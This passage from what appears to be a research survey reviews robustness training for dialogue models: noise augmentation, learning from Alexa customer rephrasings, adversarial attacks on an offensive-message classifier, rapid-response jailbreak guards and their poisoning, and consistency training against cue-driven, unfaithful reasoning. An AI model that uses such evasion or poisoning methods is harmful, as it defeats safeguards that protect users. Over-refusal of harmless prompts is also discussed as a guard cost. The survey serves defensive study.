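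Another of their experiments shows how a robustness test can mislead. Two copies of the DynoNet model each held a private database and exchanged messages to find the one entry they shared, succeeding 94% of the time. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word except the names of database items with random words, the success rate was 95%. The copies had been ignoring everything in each other's messages except those names, so they would have seemed extremely robust in a test that used only typos and paraphrases.

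### Finding the intent and the slots

In many task-oriented systems of the period, a language-understanding model first classified the user's intent and labelled the words that filled slots. In "Play a song by Bob Dylan", the intent is to play music and "Bob Dylan" fills the artist slot. The rest of the system worked from these labels, so a mistake here could lead to the wrong song or booking even if every later step worked.

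In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) simulated speech recognition errors by converting written requests to speech and transcribing the audio with a speech recogniser. The recogniser transcribed "Leicester" as "lester" and "for 3 people" as "free people". They also added disfluencies: fillers such as "um", repeated words, false starts and corrections such as "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge". A model trained on recorded human conversations chose where to put the fillers and repetitions.

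On MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about bookings and similar tasks, a model based on BERT scored an F1 of 93.4 on the original requests, 82.4 with speech errors and 86.0 with disfluencies. Word edits and paraphrases lowered the score less. After training on all four kinds of noise at once, the model scored 89.9 with speech errors and 92.7 with disfluencies, and its score on the original requests hardly changed. These results don't show whether training on one kind of noise helps with another.

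The gain on speech errors is also limited, because the model was mostly not trained to correct them. When the recogniser transcribed "Leicester" as "lester", the correct label in the data was usually "lester" too. The model therefore learned to find the destination in a garbled sentence, but another part of the system would still have to match "lester" to Leicester.

### Making noise to train on

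The easiest way to make noisy training data is to write rules. *LARD* (2022) repeats words at a random point, turning "I need to find a flight" into "I need to find find a flight". According to *Boosting Disfluency Detection with Large Language Model as Disfluency Generator* (2024), such rules produce less natural sentences than neural models do. One earlier neural method used a planner to choose where a disfluency should go and a generator to write it. Another had a language model rewrite fluent sentences as disfluent ones. Both required developers to train an extra model. The 2024 method was meant to avoid this by using a large language model as the generator. *DRIVE* (2025) later generated whole dialogues full of disfluencies for in-car systems.

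Researchers used much of this data to train disfluency detectors, which mark words for another program to delete. In "on Friday, no, sorry, Saturday", a detector should mark "Friday" but not "Saturday".

In *PSSAT*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2022) first trained the language model BART to fill in masked (hidden) words in Twitter posts, so that it picked up informal phrasing. They then masked words in ordinary requests, leaving the slot values in place, and used BART to fill the gaps. For example, "check for a turkish restaurant" became "so can you show me some turkish restaurant". To remove bad examples, they trained a labelling model on the original and generated requests, and kept the generated requests where its labels matched the expected ones.

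They compared this method with simple rules on noisy requests from the crowd-sourced test suite RADDLE. The table gives F1 scores for slots.

| Training data | Clean | Homophones | Paraphrased | Verbose | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 95.8 | 81.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 85.3 |
| Random character edits | 96.0 | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.2 | 88.1 |
| Random words deleted | 95.9 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
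| Random words inserted | 95.8 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 81.3 | 86.2 |
| Homophones substituted | 96.0 | 83.7 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 87.7 |
| PSSAT | 96.2 | 84.6 | 90.1 | 84.0 | 89.3 |

Inserting words was meant to imitate verbose users, but it slightly lowered the score on verbose requests, while random character edits raised it by 1.6 points. Real verbosity looks quite different from random insertion. For example, one user replaced "are there any museums in the centre" with "could you please search for any museums in the town centre". Several rules helped with kinds of noise they weren't designed for, but only by a few points. They might help because any change to the surrounding words makes it harder for a model to memorise fixed phrases.

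PSSAT did best in every column, but on average it recovered only 27% of the performance lost to noise, and 15% without the Twitter training. Twitter posts probably contain several of the kinds of noise in the test, so this advantage isn't clear evidence of transfer either.

*DemoNSF* (Dong, Hui and colleagues, 2023) also trained models to restore the clean request from a version with random character errors. Combined with two other training tasks and noisy examples placed before each request, this raised the slot score of the language model T5 from 62.4 to 76.6 on requests with typos, but only from 81.3 to 82.4 on verbose requests.

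They also tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT without fine-tuning. It averaged 57.2 on noisy requests with no examples in the prompt, 62.3 with clean examples and 68.3 with noisy ones. Noisy examples worked clearly better than clean ones here, unlike in most of the GPT-3.5 prompts about tables. But the researchers drew the noisy examples from a pool that contained character, word and sentence edits, so the result doesn't show that examples of one kind of edit help with another kind.

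### Synthetic noise against human noise

Synthetic noise had often failed to prepare translation models for human errors. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) at Amazon looked for the same problem in dialogue models. In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, they trained models on synthetic noise and tested them mostly on noise made by people. Trained annotators rewrote up to about 200 requests for each kind of noise, such as abbreviations, synonyms and paraphrases. Two of the test sets were generated automatically, one by capitalizing every letter and the other by inserting misspellings from a public list of errors people had made.

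Training on synthetic misspellings made the model much better at handling human ones. On ATIS, a collection of requests about air travel, slot F1 on misspelled requests rose from 86.5 to 94.6. When BERT was instead trained on misspelled text before it learned the task, the score reached only 86.8.

Training on synthetic data worked less well for abbreviations. The data contained only 40% of the abbreviations that annotators used in the ATIS requests, which included travel terms such as "tix" for "tickets". It contained 74% of those in SNIPS, a collection of more general requests. Training on abbreviations brought intent accuracy on the abbreviated requests to 98.3% for SNIPS but only 88.2% for ATIS.

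The study also tested whether training on one kind of noise helped with others. The next table gives intent accuracy on ATIS as a percentage, in bold where training and test used the same kind of noise.

| Training noise | Abbreviations | Capitals | Paraphrases | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 72.2 | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| Abbreviations | **88.2** | 72.7 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| Capitals | 84.5 | **98.2** | 83.6 | 82.3 |
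| Misspellings | 86.2 | 75.4 | 84.1 | 81.7 |
| Paraphrases | 85.2 | 70.8 | **91.4** | 91.8 |
| Punctuation | 86.9 | 67.9 | 87.5 | 85.6 |
| Synonyms | 88.2 | 72.4 | 91.0 | **90.5** |
| All seven kinds, tuned mix | **89.2** | **98.3** | **91.4** | **91.7** |

Training on synonyms helped with paraphrases almost as much as training on paraphrases did. Training on paraphrases helped with synonyms slightly more than training on synonyms did. Sengupta and colleagues call this "cross-noise robustness transfer".

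They trace the original failures to a shortcut in ATIS. The word "flight" was associated with one intent and "plane" with another, so the model predicted a different intent when an annotator used "plane" to mean "flight". Adding synonyms or paraphrases to the training data weakens that association, which would explain why training on either helped with the other. The wording in SNIPS is more varied, and neither kind of noise hurt performance much there, so training had little to recover.

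Training on one kind of noise also improved slot scores on the other, though the effect was smaller. On ATIS, training on misspellings raised the slot score on abbreviations from 78.0 to 87.8, and training on abbreviations raised the score on misspellings from 86.5 to 90.0. A similar overlap may explain this, since BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, and both kinds of noise break known words into pieces it has rarely seen together.

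Training on one kind of noise does not always make a model robust to another. On SNIPS, capital letters in the input reduced intent accuracy from 98.3% to 23.3%. Training on capital letters raised accuracy on this input to 98.7%, but training on any other single kind of noise left it below 30%.

The large gains on synonyms and paraphrases also call for caution, because the starting scores differed widely between two versions of the study. *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021), the earlier version, used the same kind of model and test sets of the same size. Before any training on noisy data, its model scored 90.9% on paraphrases and 57.6% on synonyms, compared with 77.8% and 76.8% in the later version. Paraphrase training then left the paraphrase score almost unchanged, at 90.5%. Both versions average three training runs,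 so a gain of 13 points in one version is weaker evidence than it appears.

Even the noise that human annotators added was tidier than real use, because they added one kind at a time and were told to leave slot values, such as city names, unchanged. A developer whose system is already in use can avoid such artificial tests by collecting the system's recorded failures.

### Deleted words and shuffled words

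In *DialAug*, Poddar, Wang and Reinspach (2022) studied systems that choose a reply from a list instead of writing one. Their models turned the conversation and each candidate reply into vectors (lists of numbers) and picked the reply whose vector best matched the conversation's. They trained each model on an intact and an altered version of every conversation, teaching it to choose the same reply for both. A further loss term pulled the two versions' vectors together.

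They trained separate models on different alterations and tested each model on all the alterations. The table shows how often a model ranked the right reply first among 51 candidates in conversations about cinema tickets.

| Training alteration | Early turns removed | Words deleted | Words reordered | Typos | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 84.6 |
| Early turns removed | **85.7** | 79.9 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 84.2 |
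| Words deleted | 76.4 | **86.4** | 86.0 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| Words reordered | 75.9 | 83.9 | **89.1** | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| Random words substituted | 74.5 | 77.0 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 82.3 |

Poddar and colleagues conclude that models generalise poorly to alterations they didn't train on, citing deletion training tested on reordering, but their scores show more transfer than that. On one dataset, deletion training raised accuracy on reordered words from 76.5% to 86.0%, three quarters of the gain from training on reordering itself. On the other three datasets, where the gains were much smaller, deletion training achieved at least about half of the gain from reordering training.

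Training on deletions or reordering did not help when the early turns were missing, so a model can learn to handle disturbed sentences without learning to handle missing messages. Training on random substitutions raised accuracy on unaltered conversations from 87.8% to 89.0% but made every score in the table worse, so higher accuracy on unaltered conversations does not guarantee robustness.

Poddar and colleagues also proposed ConMix, which replaces 30% of the words in a conversation with words from another conversation in the same training batch. On a large set of Ubuntu chats, it raised accuracy with typos from 80.8% to 82.1% and with synonyms from 79.6% to 81.2%, although the model had not trained on either. Accuracy on unaltered chats also rose, from 82.8% to 83.6%, so part of the gain was a general improvement.

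### How much noise to add

Random deletion and shuffling distort text more than most user errors do. In *Evaluating Robustness of Dialogue Summarization Models*, Gupta, Gunasekara and colleagues (2023) used milder changes, based on patterns in real conversations, to test models that summarise dialogues such as customer-support chats. Some perturbations changed single utterances, for example by adding typos. Others added exchanges with no new information, such as a greeting or a request to repeat something. In one chat about a delayed train, after another message was repeated, the summary included that message instead of the agent's explanation of the delay.

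To find out how much perturbed data was useful, they fine-tuned BART on customer-support chats from Twitter. They made separate training sets for five kinds of perturbation and varied the share of perturbed dialogues from 5% to 50%. They then measured how much the summary changed when the same kind of perturbation appeared in the test:

$$\text{change} = 1 - \text{similarity}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

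Here $f(x)$ is the summary of the original dialogue and $f(\tilde{x})$ is the summary of the perturbed one. A lower value means the model is more consistent, but not necessarily better. The most over-stable model possible would give every dialogue the same summary and score zero.

| Perturbation | Share of training dialogues perturbed at the best result |
|---|---|
| Variations in vocabulary and dialect | About 45% |
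| Typos | About 40% |
| Long messages split into short ones | About 30% |
| Greetings | About 15% |
| Repetitions | About 5% |

Gupta and colleagues expected robustness to improve up to some level and then decline as the model overfitted to the perturbations in its training data. They describe the gains as inconsistent, so the percentages are a rough guide for one model and dataset. Still, a developer who perturbed 40% of the dialogues in every case would use about eight times the best amount for repetitions.

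Because each kind of noise had its own training set, the published results don't show whether a model trained on typos handles repetitions better, or whether adding one kind of noise changes how much of another the model needs. The best shares for the five kinds add up to about 135%, so a developer who wanted all five at those levels would have to put more than one kind in some dialogues. Gupta and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture, but reported only the separate results because they found them easier to interpret.

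## 2019–2024: dialogue systems that learn from their own recorded failures

Developers can record inputs that a system gets wrong instead of guessing which edits will cause trouble. A person or a program then finds the right response to each input. The developers add these pairs to the training data, retrain the system and look for inputs that the new version gets wrong. They can repeat this process for as long as the system is in use.

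A dialogue system that learns from its own failures needs some way to detect them. The "self-feeding chatbot" in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) learned both to choose its next reply and to estimate how satisfied the other speaker was. A satisfaction threshold affected how often it extracted new training examples from its conversations, and its developers periodically retrained it on all the data.

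### Build it, break it, fix it

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write offensive chat messages that a safety classifier would mislabel as safe. The crowdworkers wrote new messages instead of editing existing ones, so the messages had no clean versions, and the target response was the label "offensive".

The original classifier was a version of BERT trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. In each round, workers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would label as safe. They saw the result of every attempt, so they could adapt to the classifier's weaknesses. The researchers collected 1,000 successful attacks per round and retrained the classifier on the Wikipedia comments and all the attacks so far, holding some out for testing. From the second round on, an attack had to fool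 both the original classifier and the latest one. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier.

The table gives F1 scores for detecting offensive messages. Each round's test contained 100 attacks and 900 safe messages. The zeros in parentheses occur because the researchers kept only attacks that had already got past that classifier.

| Added training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
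|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 83.3 | 68.1 | (0) | (0) | (0) |
| 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Round 1 attacks | 81.3 | 83.0 | 71.8 | (0) | 32.1 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 78.9 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | (0) |
| Rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

Because of these zeros, the table can't show how well each classifier withstood the next round of attacks, but the workers' success rates can. In the first round, 74.3% of the messages they submitted got past the classifier. This fell to 31.1% in the second round and 18.3% in the third. The workers' average score, out of five, fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then 1.6. Having to beat two classifiers in the later rounds explains little of the drop, because fewer than 1% of the messages in each of those rounds were stopped only by the original one.

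Training on earlier attacks gave some protection against later ones. The classifier trained only on the first round of attacks scored 32.1 on the third round, while the one trained on three times as many ordinary offensive messages scored 13.7. One likely reason is that the ordinary messages were often easy to recognise. About 18% of them contained profanity, compared with less than 3% of the attacks in any round. The attacks relied more on negation, figurative language and knowledge of the world.

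The protection largely disappeared in a fourth round, when the researchers changed the task. Workers now continued a conversation, and a message could be offensive because of what came before it. In one example, a speaker said they loved to read, and a worker replied that reading the menu didn't count. The classifier from the third round received only the last message, and 76.8% of submissions got past both it and the original classifier.

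Dinan and colleagues then trained new classifiers on attacks from these conversations. The best scored 66.4 when it also received the earlier messages, but 59.0 with only the last message. Adding examples of the failure was not enough, because the classifier also needed the earlier messages, which the original design had left out.

Retraining also caused more false alarms. Over the first three rounds, the classifier went from catching 82% of offensive Wikipedia comments to catching 86%, but the share of flagged comments that were offensive fell from 85% to 71%.

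### Customers' rephrasings as corrections

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) treated customers' second attempts at failed requests as corrections. For example, when Amazon's Alexa transcribed a request as "play maj and dragons", it couldn't find the artist, and some customers tried again with "play imagine dragons". With millions of customers, a voice assistant's mistakes can be found this way without paying people to look for them.

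The researchers collected three months of anonymised requests and grouped them into sessions in which a customer's successive requests were no more than 45 seconds apart. A session counted as a failure if the customer cut Alexa off, for example with "stop", or gave up after an error message. Otherwise it counted as a success. They replaced each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, so that they could count differently worded requests for the same album together.

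From these sessions they estimated how often customers moved from one interpretation to another, and how often each interpretation ended in success. For an original interpretation $s$ and a possible replacement $t$, they calculated

$$\text{score}(t \mid s) = P(\text{success} \mid t)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$$

Here $P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$ is the probability that a customer who starts at $s$ is at $t$ after exactly $n$ more requests, and $P(\text{success} \mid t)$ is the probability that the session then ends successfully. The score is therefore the probability that a session starting at $s$ ends successfully at $t$. In an example with three sessions, customers wanted the album *Despicable Me*. Alexa's first interpretation never led directly to success, while the interpretation naming the album scored two thirds, so the system would replace the first with the second. If the original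 interpretation has the highest score, the system leaves the request unchanged.

The result is a lookup table that maps requests to rewrites, such as "play babe shark" to "play baby shark". Alexa checks the table after speech recognition and passes the rewritten request to its language-understanding model. A daily job updates the table and removes rewrites that do significantly worse than the original wording.

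Annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 rewrites to be accurate. In a live test lasting over two weeks, rewriting reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after launch, 11.8 rewrites significantly improved results for every one that significantly worsened them. A separate model judged which requests had failed, so these are estimates of customers' experience.

Some second attempts weren't corrections. The table changed a request for "carter five" by Lil Wayne to "carter four", possibly because customers had asked for a different album when the first was unavailable. The second request meant something different, as a new date in a booking request does. Other rewrites lost information, such as the change from "play swaggy playlist" to "shuffle my songs".

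### Rewriting the input or retraining the model

The lookup table leaves the language-understanding model's weights unchanged. The model receives "play baby shark" and never learns to handle "play babe shark". A developer can therefore add or delete a correction quickly, but each new mishearing needs its own entry.

Ponnusamy and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of failed requests and successful rephrasings. It could rewrite any request, but on requests with an entry in the table, its accuracy was only 55.2%, compared with 93.4% for the table. This comparison favours the table because it excludes every request without an entry, where a general model would be most useful.

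Another Amazon team, Park, Li and colleagues (2020), used rephrasings to retrain part of Alexa. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, they labeled a failed request with the interpretation of its successful rephrasing. They trained one model to find failures that better language understanding could fix and another to choose the right interpretation from Alexa's list of candidates. The second model could also label failures that no customer had rephrased. Annotators checked 1,000 of the new labels and judged 399 better than Alexa's original interpretation and 77 worse.

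The team then trained a model to reorder Alexa's candidate interpretations. Just over 3% of its training examples had corrected labels, and the rest mostly trained it to keep the existing order. The old and new versions gave the same interpretation for more than 99% of requests. Experts examined 2,000 requests on which the two versions differed. They preferred the new interpretation in 367 cases and the old one in 196, and most of the others were ties.

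In a live test, among requests where the two versions differed, the share flagged as failures fell from 72.9% to 42.2%. This appears to be a larger gain than the experts found, but their comparison is the more cautious estimate, because the kind of automatic detector that flagged these failures had also supplied the training data.

Unlike a table entry, retraining can change the response to requests that nobody has corrected, sometimes for the worse. The new version chose the wrong type of media for "Play Wings of Fire". Park and colleagues suspect this happened because similar requests usually referred to another type.

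Once a system's corrections are live, they affect the data it next learns from. If Alexa rewrites a request, the customer is reacting partly to the rewrite. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) reports that ignoring this makes the system worse over time. A version that accounted for its own rewrites reduced failures by up to 31%.

A program can also correct inputs that aren't in a table. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Feng, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to restore clean text from text with spelling errors and other perturbations. During training, the model generated several corrections, and an extra loss term trained it to rank the ones closer to the right answer higher. On Chinese text with a broad mixture of errors, the model scored an F1 of 66.8, compared with 59.6 for the best earlier method. Feng and colleagues also used it to correct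 text before passing it to other language models, which they did not retrain.

### Synthetic misunderstandings and a model's own errors

Developers of a new system have no customer logs to learn from. Standard dialogue datasets don't help much, because the people who wrote them were paid to hold tidy conversations and rarely misunderstood each other. In *CoPrUS*, Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig (2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to add misunderstandings to the booking conversations in MultiWOZ.

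The model first wrote a confused message from the user, then the system's attempt to clear up the confusion. In some of these messages, the user didn't understand the system's last message and said so at once. In others, the user noticed an earlier misunderstanding later, or asked a question only vaguely related to the booking. The original conversation then resumed, so the user's goal and the existing labels stayed the same. A second language model scored each new message from 1 to 5. The program made up to ten attempts and kept the first that scored at least 4, or the best if none did. When people rated 100 of the messages, their scores matched the second model's exactly in only 28% of cases.

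The dataset contains nearly 1,900 altered conversations. Models trained on it performed about as well as models trained on the original conversations. For example, one model tracked every detail of the user's request correctly in 53.0% of turns, compared with 52.7% after training on the originals. But Steindl and colleagues didn't measure whether the models became better at recovering from misunderstandings, which was the purpose of the new data. The data also covers only users who misunderstand the system, so a system that misunderstands the user, such as by mishearing a destination, needs different training.

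In *CorrectionLM*, Lee, Cheng and Ostendorf (2024) used a model's actual errors. They had Llama-3-8B fill in the user's slots and update them after each turn. They ran it on a small set of training conversations and paired each prediction with the correct label. They then fine-tuned a second copy to produce the correct label from the conversation and the first copy's prediction. The prompt also contained similar conversations with the first copy's predictions and their corrections.

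In use, the first copy makes a prediction and the second revises it. The scores below are the percentages of turns in which every detail is correct. SGD is a collection of conversations about many services, and 77% of the turns in its test set involve at least one type of service absent from its training set.

| Method | MultiWOZ | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, first prediction | 40.1 | 16.6 |
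| Correction examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 41.5 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning on corrections, no examples in the prompt | 52.4 | 16.9 |
| Both (CorrectionLM) | 56.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o, first prediction | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o, revised by CorrectionLM | 57.4 | 40.5 |

Fine-tuning without examples in the prompt raised the score by 12.3 points on MultiWOZ but by only 0.3 on SGD. Lee and colleagues suggest that SGD's unfamiliar services explain the difference. When the prompt included examples, the fine-tuned model also improved on services missing from its training data, though it gained most on familiar ones. This shows that the improvement transfers to new services, but not that the model can withstand new kinds of perturbation.

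The fine-tuned copy also improved GPT-4o's predictions, although it had trained only on Llama's mistakes. The result was only slightly better than when it revised Llama's predictions, so much of the improvement may come from the fine-tuned copy's own ability to do the task. The main comparisons do not include a version of Llama fine-tuned on the same labels without its earlier mistakes, so it is unclear how much the recorded errors helped.

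### One observed jailbreak, many variants

A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusal. Developers may see only a few examples of a new jailbreak before they have to respond. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a few examples are enough.

The researchers chose six jailbreak strategies and gave the defender as few as one successful example of each. A language model summarised how each example worked and wrote variants of it for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers used these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts to fine-tune a guard, a separate model that reads each prompt before the chatbot does and blocks suspected jailbreaks. They did not retrain the chatbot.

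They measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain the unwanted response, averaged over three chatbots. With one example per strategy, the updated guard reduced this rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same form and by 93.6% on unseen variants of the same strategies, such as those that encoded the request differently. Filters that searched for text patterns also worked well on the observed forms but lost more of their effect on the variants.

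When the researchers only repeated the observed jailbreaks in the training data, about 12% of attacks succeeded across the two tests combined. Training on the full set of generated variants reduced this to about 1.3%, even though some of the generated prompts were poor imitations that no longer contained a harmful request.

A guard can also stop attacks by blocking too much. This leads to over-refusal, in which a system refuses harmless requests because they look harmful. Refusals rose only slightly here, but the harmless prompts in the test came from the same collection as those in the training data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped the guard.

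Every test attack used one of the six strategies in the guard's training data, so the "out-of-distribution" results show transfer to new forms of known strategies, not to unrelated attacks. Training on five strategies and testing on the sixth would have been a harder test.

Later work on changing attacks suggests that this gap matters. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of prompts from early 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They also retrained it every week, using its own judgements as labels for the new prompts. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. Weekly retraining with human labels worked about equally well.

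Retraining the detector on its own labels works only if attacks change gradually. If it labels an entirely new attack as harmless, the wrong label goes into its next training set. The researchers added a second method, which separates a suspected jailbreak from its harmful request and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. This method missed more ordinary jailbreaks than the retrained detector but caught some algorithm-generated attacks that the detector had missed.

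### Is the defender always one step behind?

A system can learn only from failures that have already happened and that a developer has noticed. The workers who attacked Dinan and colleagues' classifier still found new attacks in every round, and they were much more successful once they could use the earlier messages in a conversation. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can identify a successful jailbreak after the chatbot has responded, so an attack that nobody detects leads to no update.

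The argument for fast updates is that many attackers reuse the same jailbreak, so blocking it soon after its first success would stop most later attempts. The results from *JailbreaksOverTime* are consistent with this, but they don't establish that real attackers behave this way, because the researchers built much of the reuse into the data. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset came from 76 templates, which the researchers sampled according to votes on a website. They also assumed that attackers would not change their prompts in response to the detector.

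The delay matters more when a single failure can do more harm. If Alexa plays the wrong song, the customer can ask again, and the correction can help thousands of others. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response suits misuse that requires prolonged use of a jailbroken system, because developers have time to intervene. It may be inadequate when a single response could cause serious harm. Those cases require protection against previously unseen attacks, and their experiments provide little evidence that rapid response offers it.

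*Rapid Poison* reports that Anthropic nevertheless uses the Rapid Response framework in its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections for its more capable models. This shows that the company considers the method practical, but it doesn't show how many attacks the method stops. The paper also demonstrates that attackers can plant misleading examples in the data used for updates, causing the guard to block harmless prompts or let jailbreaks through. Retraining quickly leaves developers less time to check for such examples.

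## 2024–2025: the model's own clean answer as the training target

A rail-booking model may correctly say that the train from Leeds to York is direct, but agree with a user who adds, "I'm fairly sure you change at Harrogate." The developer can use the model's answer to the clean prompt, without the remark, as the training target for the perturbed one. The developer doesn't need to know the timetable, only that the remark shouldn't affect the answer.

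The methods in earlier sections used corrections from annotators, customers or existing labels. The methods in this section use the model's own answer to the clean prompt, so they work only if that answer is good. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines how this training can reinforce the model's faults when the answer is bad.

### Roots in consistency regularization

This approach descends from consistency regularization, which trains a model to make the same prediction before and after a change to its input. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, used it to learn from text without labels. They translated unlabelled film reviews into French and back to produce paraphrases, then trained a classifier to treat each paraphrase like the original. For a labelled review $x'$ with label $y'$ and an unlabelled review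 $x$ with paraphrase $\tilde{x}$, the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x') \;-\; \lambda \sum_k p_{\bar\theta}(k \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(k \mid \tilde{x})$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled data. The sum runs over the possible labels $k$ and is smallest when the prediction for the paraphrase matches the prediction for the original. The weights $\bar\theta$ are a copy of the current weights that stays fixed during each training step, so the prediction for the paraphrase moves towards the prediction for the original and not the other way round. The number $\lambda$, usually 1, sets the balance between the two terms. With 20 labelled reviews, the classifier had an error rate of 4.2%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which had trained on 25,000.

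Xie and colleagues argued that the edits must preserve the correct label and should be varied. If each review is a point, and a line joins any two reviews that an edit can turn into each other, one labelled review can determine the label of every review connected to it, even through a long chain of edits. Variety helps because varied paraphrases connect more reviews than tiny changes do. But the argument covers only inputs that the training edits can reach, so it gives no reason to expect protection against a different kind of edit.

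Researchers later adapted the idea to models that write whole responses. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied it to reworded instructions. They first fine-tuned a model on several wordings of each instruction, then trained it further with rewards from the fine-tuned model itself, so they needed no human ratings.

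These methods are also forms of self-distillation. According to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the teacher can be the same model as the student, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. In the two methods below, the teacher is the model before training, and it receives the clean prompt while the student receives the perturbed one.

### Training against a user's suggestion

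Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, wanted to stop misleading cues in a prompt from biasing a model's chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps it writes out before its answer. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt contained a cue favouring the opposite answer, it argued that the oil would break down and increase them. The reasoning looked plausible and didn't mention the cue, so a reader couldn't tell from it what had changed the answer. The researchers checked 1,040 responses that followed a misleading cue, and for seven of the nine types of cue, none of the responses mentioned it.

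Their remedy, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

1. Give the model a clean question and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue that favours one of the answer options, chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded response when it reads the question with the cue.

The loss is the standard one for language models, with a target that the model wrote before training:

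$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

If the cue in step 2 always favoured a wrong answer, the model could reduce its loss by learning to reject whatever the user suggested. Because the choice is random, the suggestion is sometimes right, and the model gains nothing by following or avoiding it.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on one type of cue, a user's suggestion such as "I think the answer is (B)". GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of it. The researchers also added a negated version, in which the user doubts an answer, and varied where the cue appeared in the prompt. The training data contained 10,000 pairs (half with reasoning, half with only an answer) and 10,000 ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own responses. The researchers did not check whether the targets were correct. GPT-3.5 answered only 59% of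 the questions from one training source correctly, so many of those targets must have been wrong.

A control model received the same amount of training on GPT-3.5's own responses, but with clean prompts.

The researchers measured the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often a model chooses a particular wrong answer $b$ when a cue favours it:

$$\text{biased reasoning rate} = P(b \mid \tilde{x}) - P(b \mid x)$$

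Before training, GPT-3.5 chose the wrong answer 35.5% of the time when a user suggested it and 12.5% of the time when no one did. The difference, 23 percentage points, excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

### Transfer to eight other cues

All the test questions came from different datasets than the training questions, and eight of the nine cues did not appear in training. The table gives biased reasoning rates in percentage points, averaged over eight training runs for each fine-tuned model, with the trained cue in bold.

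| Cue | Original GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 23 | 16 | **3** |
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model must explain a wrong answer inserted as its own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Example in the prompt has a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black squares mark the right answers in examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
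| Outcomes of bets match the right answers in examples, then don't | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong answer | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Two options swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Asking "Are you sure?" and swapping the options don't favour any particular answer, so for these two the table shows how often the model changed its answer.

BCT reduced biased reasoning by 86% on the trained cue and by an average of 37% on the held-out ones. The control, fine-tuned only on clean prompts, reduced it by 12% on the held-out cues, so clean prompts alone produced about a third of the improvement. On the black squares cue, they produced more than half. BCT still reduced biased reasoning more than the control did on seven of the eight held-out cues, which is stronger evidence of transfer than most of the earlier experiments provide.

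The gains don't follow an obvious pattern. Training on suggestions helped a lot with wrongly answered examples but much less with wrong answers inserted as the model's own, although both, like suggestions, present a particular answer as right. It also helped with the black squares, which contain no written claim about the answer.

Flawed arguments remained a serious problem. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copied the faulty steps into its own reasoning, whereas other cues mostly drew it towards an answer. BCT didn't reduce the model's sensitivity to the order of the options either. In that case the prompt contains no additional text to ignore, and no clean version exists to learn from, because two options must always appear in some order.

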